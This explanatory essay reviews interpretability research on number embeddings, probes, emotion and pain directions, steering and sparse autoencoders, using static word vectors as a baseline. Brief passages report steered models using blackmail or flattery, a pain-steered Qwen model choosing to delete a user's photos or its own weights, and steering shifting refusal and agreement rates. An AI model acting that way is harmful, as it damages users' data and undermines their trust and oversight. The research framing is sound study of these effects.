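Many LLMs have a separate token for every whole number up to some limit, which is 999 in Llama 3. Such a model has separate input embeddings for 47 and 48 and doesn't receive their digits. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for repeating patterns in these embeddings. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with tokens for 0 to 520, they found strong patterns with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pre-trained models had similar patterns.

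Periodic number representations look like modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T, so n mod 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and n mod 10 is the last digit. Zhou and colleagues concluded that LLMs learn periodic features in pre-training and use them for addition, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses them even to add months, weekdays and hours.

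### What a Fourier peak is

Suppose one entry of each number's embedding is 1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. We can detect this pattern by multiplying the entries by a test wave with the same values and adding up the products. Every product is 1, so the total for the numbers 0 to 999 is 1,000. If the entry instead grew slowly and steadily with the number, the product for each even number would nearly cancel the product for the odd number after it.

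The Fourier transform repeats this test for many periods. For N embeddings e(n) and a wave of frequency ν, which has a period of 1/ν numbers, it computes

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn), with n running from 0 to N − 1.

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the wave can start anywhere in its cycle. The power ‖F_ν‖² is the sum of the squared magnitudes over all entries of the embedding. A Fourier peak is a frequency with much more power than the frequencies next to it. A single pattern that repeats every ten numbers can produce several peaks, because waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2 all fit into ten a whole number of times.

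### Round numbers in the raw counts

In *Convergent Evolution*, a follow-up from the same group, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched far more widely. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in Llama and DeepSeek models, in LLMs that are not transformers, and in GloVe and fastText. The peaks also appeared in a count of how often each number token occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

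The counts have peaks because people like round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports 14,819 uses of 100 in the British National Corpus (about 100 million words), compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) found that the frequency of the numbers 1 to 99 in six languages fell roughly as 1/n². Multiples of 10 were much more common than this trend predicts, multiples of 5 were also more common, and multiples of 3 and 2 were slightly more common, while divisibility by 7 made no difference.

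Round numbers alone can produce a peak at period 2. Suppose every number from 0 to 999 occurs once in a text, except that multiples of ten occur twice. Under the odd–even test wave, the single occurrences cancel, and the 100 extra occurrences contribute 100 to the sum because they are all even numbers. The list therefore has a peak at period 2, although 37 and 38 occur equally often. The extra occurrences produce equally strong components at periods 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2.5.

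This weakens one of the original arguments that the peaks reflect learned numerical structure. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition problems alone, and it developed no peaks. But they built those problems from all pairs of numbers between 0 and 260, so every number appeared equally often as an input. A network that learned only how often each number appears would also have developed no peaks.

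Zhou and colleagues had a second argument, which the counts do not affect. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch on addition reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when it started with frozen embeddings from a pre-trained model. Those embeddings contained something useful for addition, but the experiment does not show that the peaks were the useful part.

Related studies used controls that could not rule out number counts in the training text as the cause of periodic representations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that eight LLMs agreed perfectly on which 63 frequencies were strongest in their number embeddings, whereas embeddings of randomly chosen word pieces showed no such agreement. Random word pieces have no shared numerical order and nothing like the higher counts of multiples of ten, so the LLMs could agree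 because they all trained on text with similar number counts.

### Reading the remainder with a probe

Fu and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They trained several networks with about 300 million parameters each on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. For each network, they trained a linear probe to predict n mod T from the embedding of n and tested it on numbers left out of the probe's training.

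They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ multiplied by 100 is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe, for any T. The table includes Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that keeps a running state like an LSTM but updates it differently. PPMI is the matrix of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero.

| System | κ for odd or even (T = 2) | κ for the last digit (T = 10) |
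|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| word2vec | – | 29 |
| PPMI | – | 27 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Counts of number tokens | about 0 | about 0 |

All six have the peaks, so a peak is no evidence that a network has sorted numbers by their remainders. The evidence has to come from the probe, which recovers the last digit for 87% of numbers from the Transformer's embeddings, 36% from word2vec's and about 10% from the counts. The finding therefore holds up against the baselines.

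Fu and colleagues did not run the probe on GloVe or fastText, so it is unknown whether those vectors would pass. Word2vec's score suggests that GloVe would do moderately well. FastText might do better simply because it builds vectors from spelling, and numbers such as 147 and 247 end in the same characters. *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (2021) had already used similar probes to test whether numbers were even or divisible by 3 or 4, with GloVe, skip-gram and fastText vectors as baselines.

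The probe reads input embeddings, which are fixed vectors in both the Transformer and word2vec, so the Transformer's lead is not contextual computation in the sense used so far. The lead comes from how the vectors were trained, and the details of training matter a good deal. The Transformer scored 85 when trained with Muon, a recent algorithm, but the same network trained on the same text with AdamW, the more common choice, scored 72.

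### How a strong peak can coexist with mixed-up classes

Fu and colleagues also proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient. Sort the numbers into T classes by remainder and add up the power at every frequency that fits the period:

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖².

They showed that Φ_T/N equals the variance of the class averages around the overall average. If Φ_T is zero, all the classes have the same average embedding. Logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues used, then can't beat chance, because fitting it to such classes sets all its weights to zero. Their broader conclusion that no linear probe can beat chance is slightly too strong, because a well-placed linear boundary can still do so when the classes have different shapes.

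The second half of the theorem shows that a large Φ_T does not guarantee that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. For any T, any power C and any margin ε, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier exceeds an accuracy of 1/T + ε. This is possible because Φ_T measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely the members of each class scatter around them.

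The proof uses embeddings with a single entry. Write each number as n = r + mT. For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. Then set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The Bm part has the same average in every class, so Φ_T depends on A but not on B, and equals NA²(T² − 1)/12. With 1,000 numbers and A = 1, Φ₁₀ is 8,250 for any value of B.

Suppose each number from 0 to 999 is represented by its last digit plus B times its number of tens. If B = 0.001, 47 becomes 7.004. Every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, and a linear probe can get every last digit right. If B = 1, 47 becomes 7 + 4 = 11, as do nine other numbers, including 29, 38 and 56. The thousand numbers share only 109 values, and numbers with the same value always have different last digits, so no classifier can get more than 109 of them right, or 10.9%. But the spectrum's peak at period 10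 still has about 100 times the power of the neighbouring frequencies.

The published proof uses an even larger B, which makes the last digits alternate in order along the line. At B = 10 the formula gives e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. The power at period 10 is still 8,250, but the neighbouring frequencies have just as much, so there is no visible peak. B = 1 resembles the LSTM and the counts more closely.

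In this example, m is roughly the size of the number, and size is a likely source of scatter in real vectors too. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that GloVe and word2vec accurately encode the magnitude of numbers up to 1,000. Counts have a simpler version of the same problem. They fall so steeply as numbers get larger that 7 is far more common than 990, and no single cutoff on counts can pick out the round numbers.

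Real embeddings have many entries, so a probe can look for a direction in which the classes are far apart and the scatter is small. The best ratio of the two variances is

max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v),

where S_B describes the spread of the class averages and S_W the scatter within classes. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its best ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Its scatter was extremely uneven, with 8,569 times as much variance in the widest direction as in the narrowest. According to bounds that Fu and colleagues derived, scatter this uneven leaves a factor of about 77,000 between the lowest and highest ratios that the same peak allows.

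LSTMs can learn remainders, although this one failed to. When Fu and colleagues added shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer, as transformers have, κ rose to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit. Without the shortcuts, the LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the counts, and its number embeddings probably contained little information beyond the counts. Word2vec did better than the LSTM without shortcuts despite being much simpler, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

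Fu and colleagues leave open whether the same gap between peaks and separable classes exists for the circles of weekdays and months.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer on altered versions of the same text to find out where the separable classes come from. Each alteration removed one kind of information about numbers.

| Training condition | What it removes | κ for the last digit |
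|---|---|---|
| Original text | Nothing | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | Links among larger groups of numbers | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | Most links between numbers | 53 |
| Every number isolated | All links between numbers | 45 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 52 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | Everything but adjacent pairs | 41 |
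| Numbers swapped between documents | Links between numbers and the surrounding words | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random | Everything but the counts | about 0 |

For the isolated numbers, the text itself stayed the same, but the researchers blocked attention between the segments around different numbers. In the swapped version, each document received a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. The numbers still followed one another in realistic ways, but no longer fitted the words around them. In the last version, every number was an independent random draw, with common numbers drawn more often. (In the original text, by contrast, a writer who puts "nearly" before a number is probably about to use a round one.)

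The peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. Even the random draws preserved them, which confirms that the counts are enough to produce peaks in a trained Transformer. The probe scores fell in every condition, and no single kind of information accounts for all of the original score. The drops don't measure exactly how much each kind contributes, because the kinds overlap and a Transformer that only sees two tokens at a time learns less about everything.

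With two-token windows, which contain only adjacent pairs, the Transformer still scored 41, compared with 29 for word2vec on the original text. Pair statistics therefore support a higher score than word2vec got from them, so only part of the gap between word2vec's 29 and the Transformer's 85 comes from the Transformer's use of longer contexts.

Fu and colleagues also trained two of these networks further on addition problems with six and nine digits. The network first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. This is consistent with separable classes being useful, but the second network also lacked everything else that can be learned about numbers from text.

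### Remainders without text, and in larger models

Separable classes can also arise with no ordinary text at all. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and the probes became nearly perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10. The tokens explain why. The network handles three digits at a time, so each token of the answer is

(a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching three-digit pieces. The task itself requires remainders. When all the inputs and answers were single tokens, nothing in the task required them, and the probes stayed near chance.

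The separable classes also depended on the number base. Training on sums written in base 15 produced classes for 3, 5 and 15 instead. Training in base 16 produced none, which Fu and colleagues attribute to 16 not being a product of two coprime numbers greater than 1. People's preference for round numbers cannot explain these results, so the same test result can have different causes.

The last digit is no longer a demanding test for existing LLMs. Fu and colleagues probed eight, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and κ was above 99 for all of them. Remainders after division by 3 or 7 are harder because they depend on all the digits. For division by 3, κ was about zero in GPT-2 but 99.8 in Llama-3-8B and 98.8 in DeepSeek-V3. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 scored well above chance, with a κ of 84.

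Some LLM embeddings encode a number's exact value as well as its remainders. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe, built around sine and cosine waves, that recovered the value of unseen numbers almost perfectly from most of the models tested. The probe scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. The exception among the models was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely showed the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require a clear wave pattern in the embeddings.

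Štefánik and colleagues later recovered numbers in ordinary sentences from the activations of intermediate layers, usually with over 90% accuracy. They attribute the consistency across layers mainly to the model carrying the input embedding forward, so most of this accuracy may already be achievable at layer 0.

Exact values and remainders after division by 7 are much stronger evidence of numerical structure than a peak at period 10, because a model cannot derive them from the counts. But the 300-million-parameter Transformer, trained on the same 10 billion tokens as word2vec, also scored near chance on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, so some of the large models' advantage may come from more training text, as with coordinates.

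## Do directions for pain and emotion encode more than vocabulary?

Place names and numbers are short inputs, so fixed vectors are an obvious comparison. Studies of emotion and pain use whole sentences and stories, where context could matter much more. Their findings also come up in debates about the welfare of AI systems. The usual null model for these studies averages the word vectors in each text.

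### How researchers build a direction

Most of these studies compute a difference of means instead of training a probe. The researcher collects target texts that have the property and control texts that don't, saves an activation h for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over target texts) − (mean of h over control texts).

A new text's score is the dot product of its activation with v. The two sets of texts may also differ by accident, for example in style, and v will include that difference. Researchers therefore often remove the directions along which neutral or control texts already vary most. If u₁ to u_k are the principal components that account for half of that variance, the cleaned direction is

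v̂ = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_k·v)u_k.

Cleaning the directions can also remove useful information. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Cleaning made the directions better at telling emotions apart, but not consistently better at telling positive from negative texts.

With averaged static vectors, the method becomes very simple. If a text has words w₁ to w_n, its score is

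v·(w₁ + … + w_n)/n = (v·w₁ + … + v·w_n)/n.

A pain direction in a static embedding model amounts to a list of words with a fixed score for each, and a text's score is the average of its words' scores. An LLM's direction encodes more than vocabulary, in this sense, if it gives results that no such list can give.

### Emotions in stories that don't name them

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM from Anthropic. They had the model write 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They instructed it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, used these averages to build a direction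 for each emotion, and cleaned the directions using neutral dialogues.

The 171 directions formed a pattern familiar from psychology. The main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how agitated it is). Steering with the directions changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues interpreted the directions as encoding the broad concept of each emotion. They call these "functional emotions", without implying that the model feels anything.

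The ban on naming the emotion was meant to make the directions reflect concepts rather than emotion words. Barenholtz objects that it leaves in all the vocabulary associated with those words. In one sample story for *desperate*, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Static vectors can capture this association because words like *arrest* often occur near *desperate*.

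Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication corpus by Foluso Ogunlana. Ogunlana used the same prompt with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to generate stories for 12 emotions. Of the 1,300 generated texts, Ogunlana discarded 493, almost all because they named an emotion, which the prompt forbade. The final corpus had 709 stories. Barenholtz tested the static directions on 188 of them, whose topics did not occur in the rest.

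The static directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. When used to pick one emotion from all twelve, they were right 41% to 51% of the time. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time.

Barenholtz also built directions without stories, by taking the static vector for each emotion word and subtracting the average vector of the other eleven. These directions reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 and an accuracy of 28% to 33%. The words that appear near *desperate* in ordinary text are thus enough to recognize many stories that don't contain it.

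Stories written by an LLM under a ban could contain unusually many stock phrases, so the analysis also covered GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. Static embeddings had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing the comments that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, about a quarter of the data, lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

These results show that a ban on emotion words doesn't rule out vocabulary as an explanation. Nobody ran Claude on these stories, so we don't know how much better it is. Choosing among 12 emotions is also much easier than choosing among 171, which include near-synonyms such as *afraid* and *scared*. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a better test, using scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. The average word vector hardly changes between these scenarios, so it couldn't explain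 a large change in the emotion scores.

### What the layers add to emotion

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is a replication on another LLM that makes the missing comparison within a single model. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with no assistant training. As a layer-0 baseline, the study averaged Gemma's own input embeddings over the same stories.

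| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first component with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of the directions for *afraid* and *scared* | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of the whole layout to that at layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Much of the layout is present before any processing. It hardly gets closer to its later form over the first twenty or so layers, then changes quickly between layers 22 and 26.

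Arousal is the exception, and Hollowell concludes that "the network has to build arousal for itself". This goes beyond the evidence, because the table compares arousal only with the second principal component, and a property can be easy to decode without dominating any one component. Hollowell cites earlier work that recovered human emotion ratings from static vectors, including one study in which valence appeared among the leading components but arousal did not. A probe for arousal at layer 0 would be a fairer test.

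LLM activations have the same problem. In Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, the best single component of the emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B correlated with arousal at only 0.54, but a combination of several reached 0.87. (The regression had only 27 emotions to fit, so some of this may be luck.)

Some independent evidence supports the idea that arousal needs context. When Sun and colleagues applied their axes to 44,728 isolated words, the scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word doesn't provide. However, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because its correlation was strong only in late layers and when all 171 emotions were included.

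### A pain direction in 25 models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain, as opposed to fear, sadness or unpleasantness in general. They define pain broadly, including grief and humiliation. Their dataset has 200 short sentences in ten categories. Five cover physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and the other five are controls: fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral statements. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". A second version uses rigid templates in which only one or two key words change.

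They built the direction from activations at the final colon in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It separated pain from the controls in every model, including those not trained as assistants. Independent reviewers of the study tested whether keywords could do the same. Their best keyword classifier did much worse, and they concluded that the separation isn't lexical. Barenholtz then ran the analysis with static vectors. The table gives AUC on held-out sentences.

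| System | Natural sentences | Templated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best keyword classifier | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 25 LLMs | 0.91–1.00 | 0.82–0.94 |

The reviewers' conclusion was too strong. As with verb tense, static vectors can handle words missing from the training sentences, which keyword counts can't. But the LLMs still do better on natural sentences, where their median is 0.98, so they put about 2% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% to 15% for static vectors.

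Every LLM also separated pain from intense positive experiences, but the static direction did this poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71. This comparison is a useful control because both kinds of text are dramatic.

A model can score low on another control without understanding negation. The control sentences describe painful situations but state explicitly that the person feels no pain. On a scale where pain sentences score about +0.7 and the usual controls about −0.7, these sentences scored between −0.4 and +0.3 in the LLMs and between −0.07 and −0.67 with static vectors. Static vectors can't process negation, so their scores must come from the words themselves, perhaps ones like *numb* or *nothing*.

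Beating a word-based baseline means little if the baseline doesn't work properly. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a number game in which one choice brings pain or pleasure. A linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers, though they scored it on its own training prompts. Their bag-of-words baseline had an AUC of 0.26, which means it mostly ranked the prompts backwards, and they flipped this to 0.74. A working word counter should also separate the prompts perfectly, because they differ by the words *pain* and *pleasure*. The gap between 0.74 and 1.00 is therefore no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the words.

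### Why pain and fear look unrelated

In the first version of the pain study, Tagliabue and colleagues based their claim that the direction is specific to pain mainly on its low cosine similarity with the directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). In the second version, they acknowledged that these values are low partly because of how they built the directions. They had subtracted the average of all five controls, which include the fear sentences, from pain, but only the neutral sentences from fear.

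Suppose that neutral sentences have an average activation of zero, and that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events all share a distress component d. Each of these four categories also has its own component, such as p for pain and f for fear, and all components have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If we compare both pain and fear with neutral sentences, their directions are d + p and d + f, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

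Now we subtract the average of all five controls from pain instead. Three of the five contain d, so the pain direction becomes

0.4d + p − 0.2(f + e + b + s),

where e, b and s are the components specific to negative emotion, bad events and bodily sensations. Its dot product with d + f is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the cosine similarity drops to 0.12. The activations are the same as before, and pain and fear share as much distress as they ever did.

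Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt the directions in two other ways, and Barenholtz did the same with three sets of static vectors.

| What they subtracted | Fear, LLMs | Fear, static | Negative emotion, LLMs | Negative emotion, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls for pain, neutral for the rest | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
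| All controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The static vectors give results close to the LLMs' in every row, so neither the large overlap nor the distinct remainder is evidence of anything beyond word associations. The one clear difference is sadness, whose similarity with pain is 0.38 in the LLMs but 0.10 to 0.19 in the static vectors.

### The reply to the static baseline

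The third version of the pain study, dated 31 October 2026, adds a comparison with static word vectors, inspired by Barenholtz. Tagliabue and colleagues tested two sizes of GloVe, word2vec and fastText, and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on natural sentences, similar to the earlier AUCs. They accept that static vectors separate the sentences, but argue that this only requires distinguishing two sets of meanings. To reproduce the pain direction, static vectors would also need to share its other properties.

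One such property is that natural and templated sentences give similar pain directions in the LLMs, with a cosine similarity of 0.61. In the static vectors the similarity is only 0.14 to 0.30, so the direction depends much more on the wording.

The "I feel:" at the end may help explain this. At the colon, an LLM is about to predict a feeling, so its activation should contain information about which feelings are likely. Two sentences with no words in common can lead to the same prediction. Tagliabue and colleagues note that all their directions share this ending, so it can't explain why pain differs from fear, but it could still explain why the two pain directions agree. Predicting a feeling from a described situation takes contextual computation, but it is also exactly the task LLMs train on.

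The other main property involves 420 short conversations in 21 categories. In eleven categories the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting or gaslighting it (making it doubt its own perceptions). In five the user is suffering, and the other five are neutral. Tagliabue and colleagues read the activation at the point where the model is about to reply. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, and the LLM row is averaged over all 25 models. The last two columns come from the original pain sentences and a third-person version of them.

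| System | User mistreats the model | User is suffering | Neutral conversation | Mistreatment minus suffering | Pain sentences, first person | Pain sentences, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 | +1.03 | +0.84 | −0.07 |
| GloVe 100 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.23 | +0.06 | +0.70 | +1.15 |
| GloVe 300 | +0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 | +0.30 | +0.72 | +1.02 |
| word2vec | +0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 | +0.16 | +0.73 | +0.67 |
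| fastText | +0.04 | +0.48 | −0.58 | −0.44 | +0.68 | +0.29 |

Harm to the model scored above user suffering in all 25 LLMs. FastText gave the highest scores to users' descriptions of their suffering, as one would expect of a list of pain words. The static vectors also ranked the categories differently from the LLMs, and the top category varied from one set of static vectors to another.

Users who describe physical pain, such as a kidney stone, widen the gap. Their category scored −1.43 in the LLMs, the lowest of all 21 and below even casual chat. Without it, the average for user suffering rises to about −0.39, close to the average for neutral conversations, and the gap shrinks to about 0.82. The category also ranked between 16th and last in the static vectors, so its low rank in the LLMs is not by itself evidence that the direction tracks whose pain it is.

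Even so, the reply rebuts the claim that the pain direction is just a list of word scores. The strongest evidence is the contrast between the single sentences and the conversations. "The knife slices into my finger" scores high when the same speaker continues with "I feel:", but a user's report of a broken arm scores low when the model is about to reply. Fixed word scores can't easily explain both results.

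In this comparison, a static pain direction derived from 200 sentences failed to transfer to conversations. That doesn't show that static vectors lack the information needed to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. A classifier trained on the conversations could probably do so from the words alone, because insults and descriptions of grief use different words.

### Who is being hurt?

An average of word vectors can't encode who is harmed, because each pronoun contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the sentence says. Two of the controls in the third version address this.

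The harm scenarios refer to the model as "you", while suffering users write about themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote 60 kind messages to the model, such as praise and compassion. These scored −0.03 on average, between −0.35 for neutral conversations and +0.43 for harm. Kind messages therefore produce about two fifths of the rise from neutral to harm.

The other control rewrites 60 insults, denials of personhood and harsh critiques so that users aim them at themselves instead of the model. For example, "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". The average pain score fell from about +0.51 to +0.05, a drop of roughly half its rise above the neutral conversations. It fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category. Fear fell by about 0.2 and negative emotion by about 0.1, so the change affected the pain direction more than the others. Tagliabue and colleagues point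 out that users who berate themselves may come across as suffering, which would itself lower the score.

This rules out an explanation based only on the hostile words. A list of fixed word scores could still produce some of the drop if it scored *you* higher than *I*, and that would also fit the raised scores for kind messages. A fourth set of messages, in which users praise themselves, would help settle this. If word scores are fixed, switching from *you're* to *I'm* should change the score by the same amount for praise as for insults. If the change is larger for insults, the LLM must be combining the target with the content.

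Even clear evidence that the direction depends on the target would not show that the model has a state of its own. Appendix I of the pain study reports two tests of whose pain the direction might track. In one, the assistant said every line, and the activation came from the point where the *user* was about to reply. Harm to the user scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering −0.52, almost the same as in the normal arrangement. In the other, the model took on nine identities, including Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist, and harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all of them.

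These results fit a direction that tracks the pain of whoever speaks next. Such a direction would help predict dialogue, since an insulted character will probably say different things from a comforted one. Models without assistant training have the same gap, which also fits this reading. Tagliabue and colleagues consider the reading consistent with their results but not established, because they couldn't tell whether the models fully took on the characters. Threats that only make sense for an AI, such as shutdown, scored slightly lower (by 0.09) when the model played a human, an animal or an object. This small difference would be expected if the direction represented the model itself.

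Outperforming averaged word vectors shows that a model is sensitive to context, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has a pain-like state. The study also didn't test networks with random weights, so it doesn't separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

### What steering adds

Steering tests whether a direction can affect what a model does, a test that averaged word vectors can't be put through because they produce no output. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the strength increased, the continuations from all 25 models went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and most models eventually produced nonsense.

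Some of this would be expected if steering only made certain words more likely, because the direction raises the probability of words like *hurt*, *shame* and *worthless*. But the direction from the templated sentences favours physical words such as *burning* and *torture*, and steering with it also produced mostly talk of worthlessness or being overwhelmed in 23 of the 25 models. So steering doesn't simply make the models repeat the words a direction favours.

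They also fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they have feelings, then had the models choose between two buttons. The table gives the share of choices in which the 32-billion-parameter model picked the destructive button.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
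| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The effect is large and fairly specific. Of 100 further random directions, at most five matched the pain direction on any of the four comparisons, which included both photo choices and the model's choice about its own weights. The contrast with sadness is also informative, because sadness is the control direction closest to pain.

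But the model's choices weren't attempts to escape pain. When one button offered free relief and the other did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. When asked which button was better and which was worse, it gave the destructive one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. The effect also appears only in a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

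Steering forces a direction to a level it may never reach in normal use. Conversations where the user mistreated the model do raise the pain score, but the unsteered model chose the destructive button in 0 of 560 such cases. Removing the direction changed the replies to hostile users in only one of the 25 models. That isn't conclusive, because the models' normal replies showed little distress to begin with.

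Removal did have a small effect in a different task, classifying tweets as positive or negative. When Khan and colleagues removed their emotion directions from the two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions of matched size. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The models seem to make some use of these directions, but the loss could come from removing general information about sentiment.

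Steering can also work through vocabulary. Sun and colleagues found that steering along valence and arousal directions changed how often models refused requests or agreed with the user's opinions. They attribute this to what they call lexical mediation. Words that typically begin a refusal, such as *can't*, differ in valence and arousal from words that begin a helpful answer, such as *here*, so steering along these axes directly changes the probabilities of those words. They don't claim this is the only mechanism. Steering can therefore show that a direction affects behaviour without showing that it encodes more than associations between words. None of these studies steered with the part of a direction that static vectors predict and, separately, with the rest.

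Another approach is to keep emotional language out of the texts that define the direction. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained several LLMs to navigate a maze described in neutral terms, with rewards and punishments, and built directions from the rewarded and punished runs. The punishment direction aligned with directions for negative emotions, and steering with it made the models describe themselves negatively. The maze texts contained no emotional vocabulary that could have produced this alignment. However, the direction raises the probability of words for failure and impossibility, so it may still be closely tied to words in the model's output.

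## Do sparse autoencoder features reflect what a model has learned?

Researchers found the directions for pain and emotion using texts they had sorted beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions, called features, without needing sorted texts. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) reports features for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits).

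Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features may not reflect what a model has learned, even when they look like concepts. Activations depend on the text as well as the model, so the features may reflect structure in the text. An SAE might also produce readable features whether or not they match anything in the model. Researchers have tested the first possibility by applying a normal SAE to a network with random weights, and the second by applying a partly random SAE to a trained LLM.

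### How an SAE works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an LLM represents many more concepts than its activations have entries. Each concept gets a direction, and only a few concepts are active at once. If so, an activation x is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and the SAE tries to recover that set. Its encoder first computes how strongly each feature is active:

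z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b.

Here d₁ to d_m are the feature directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

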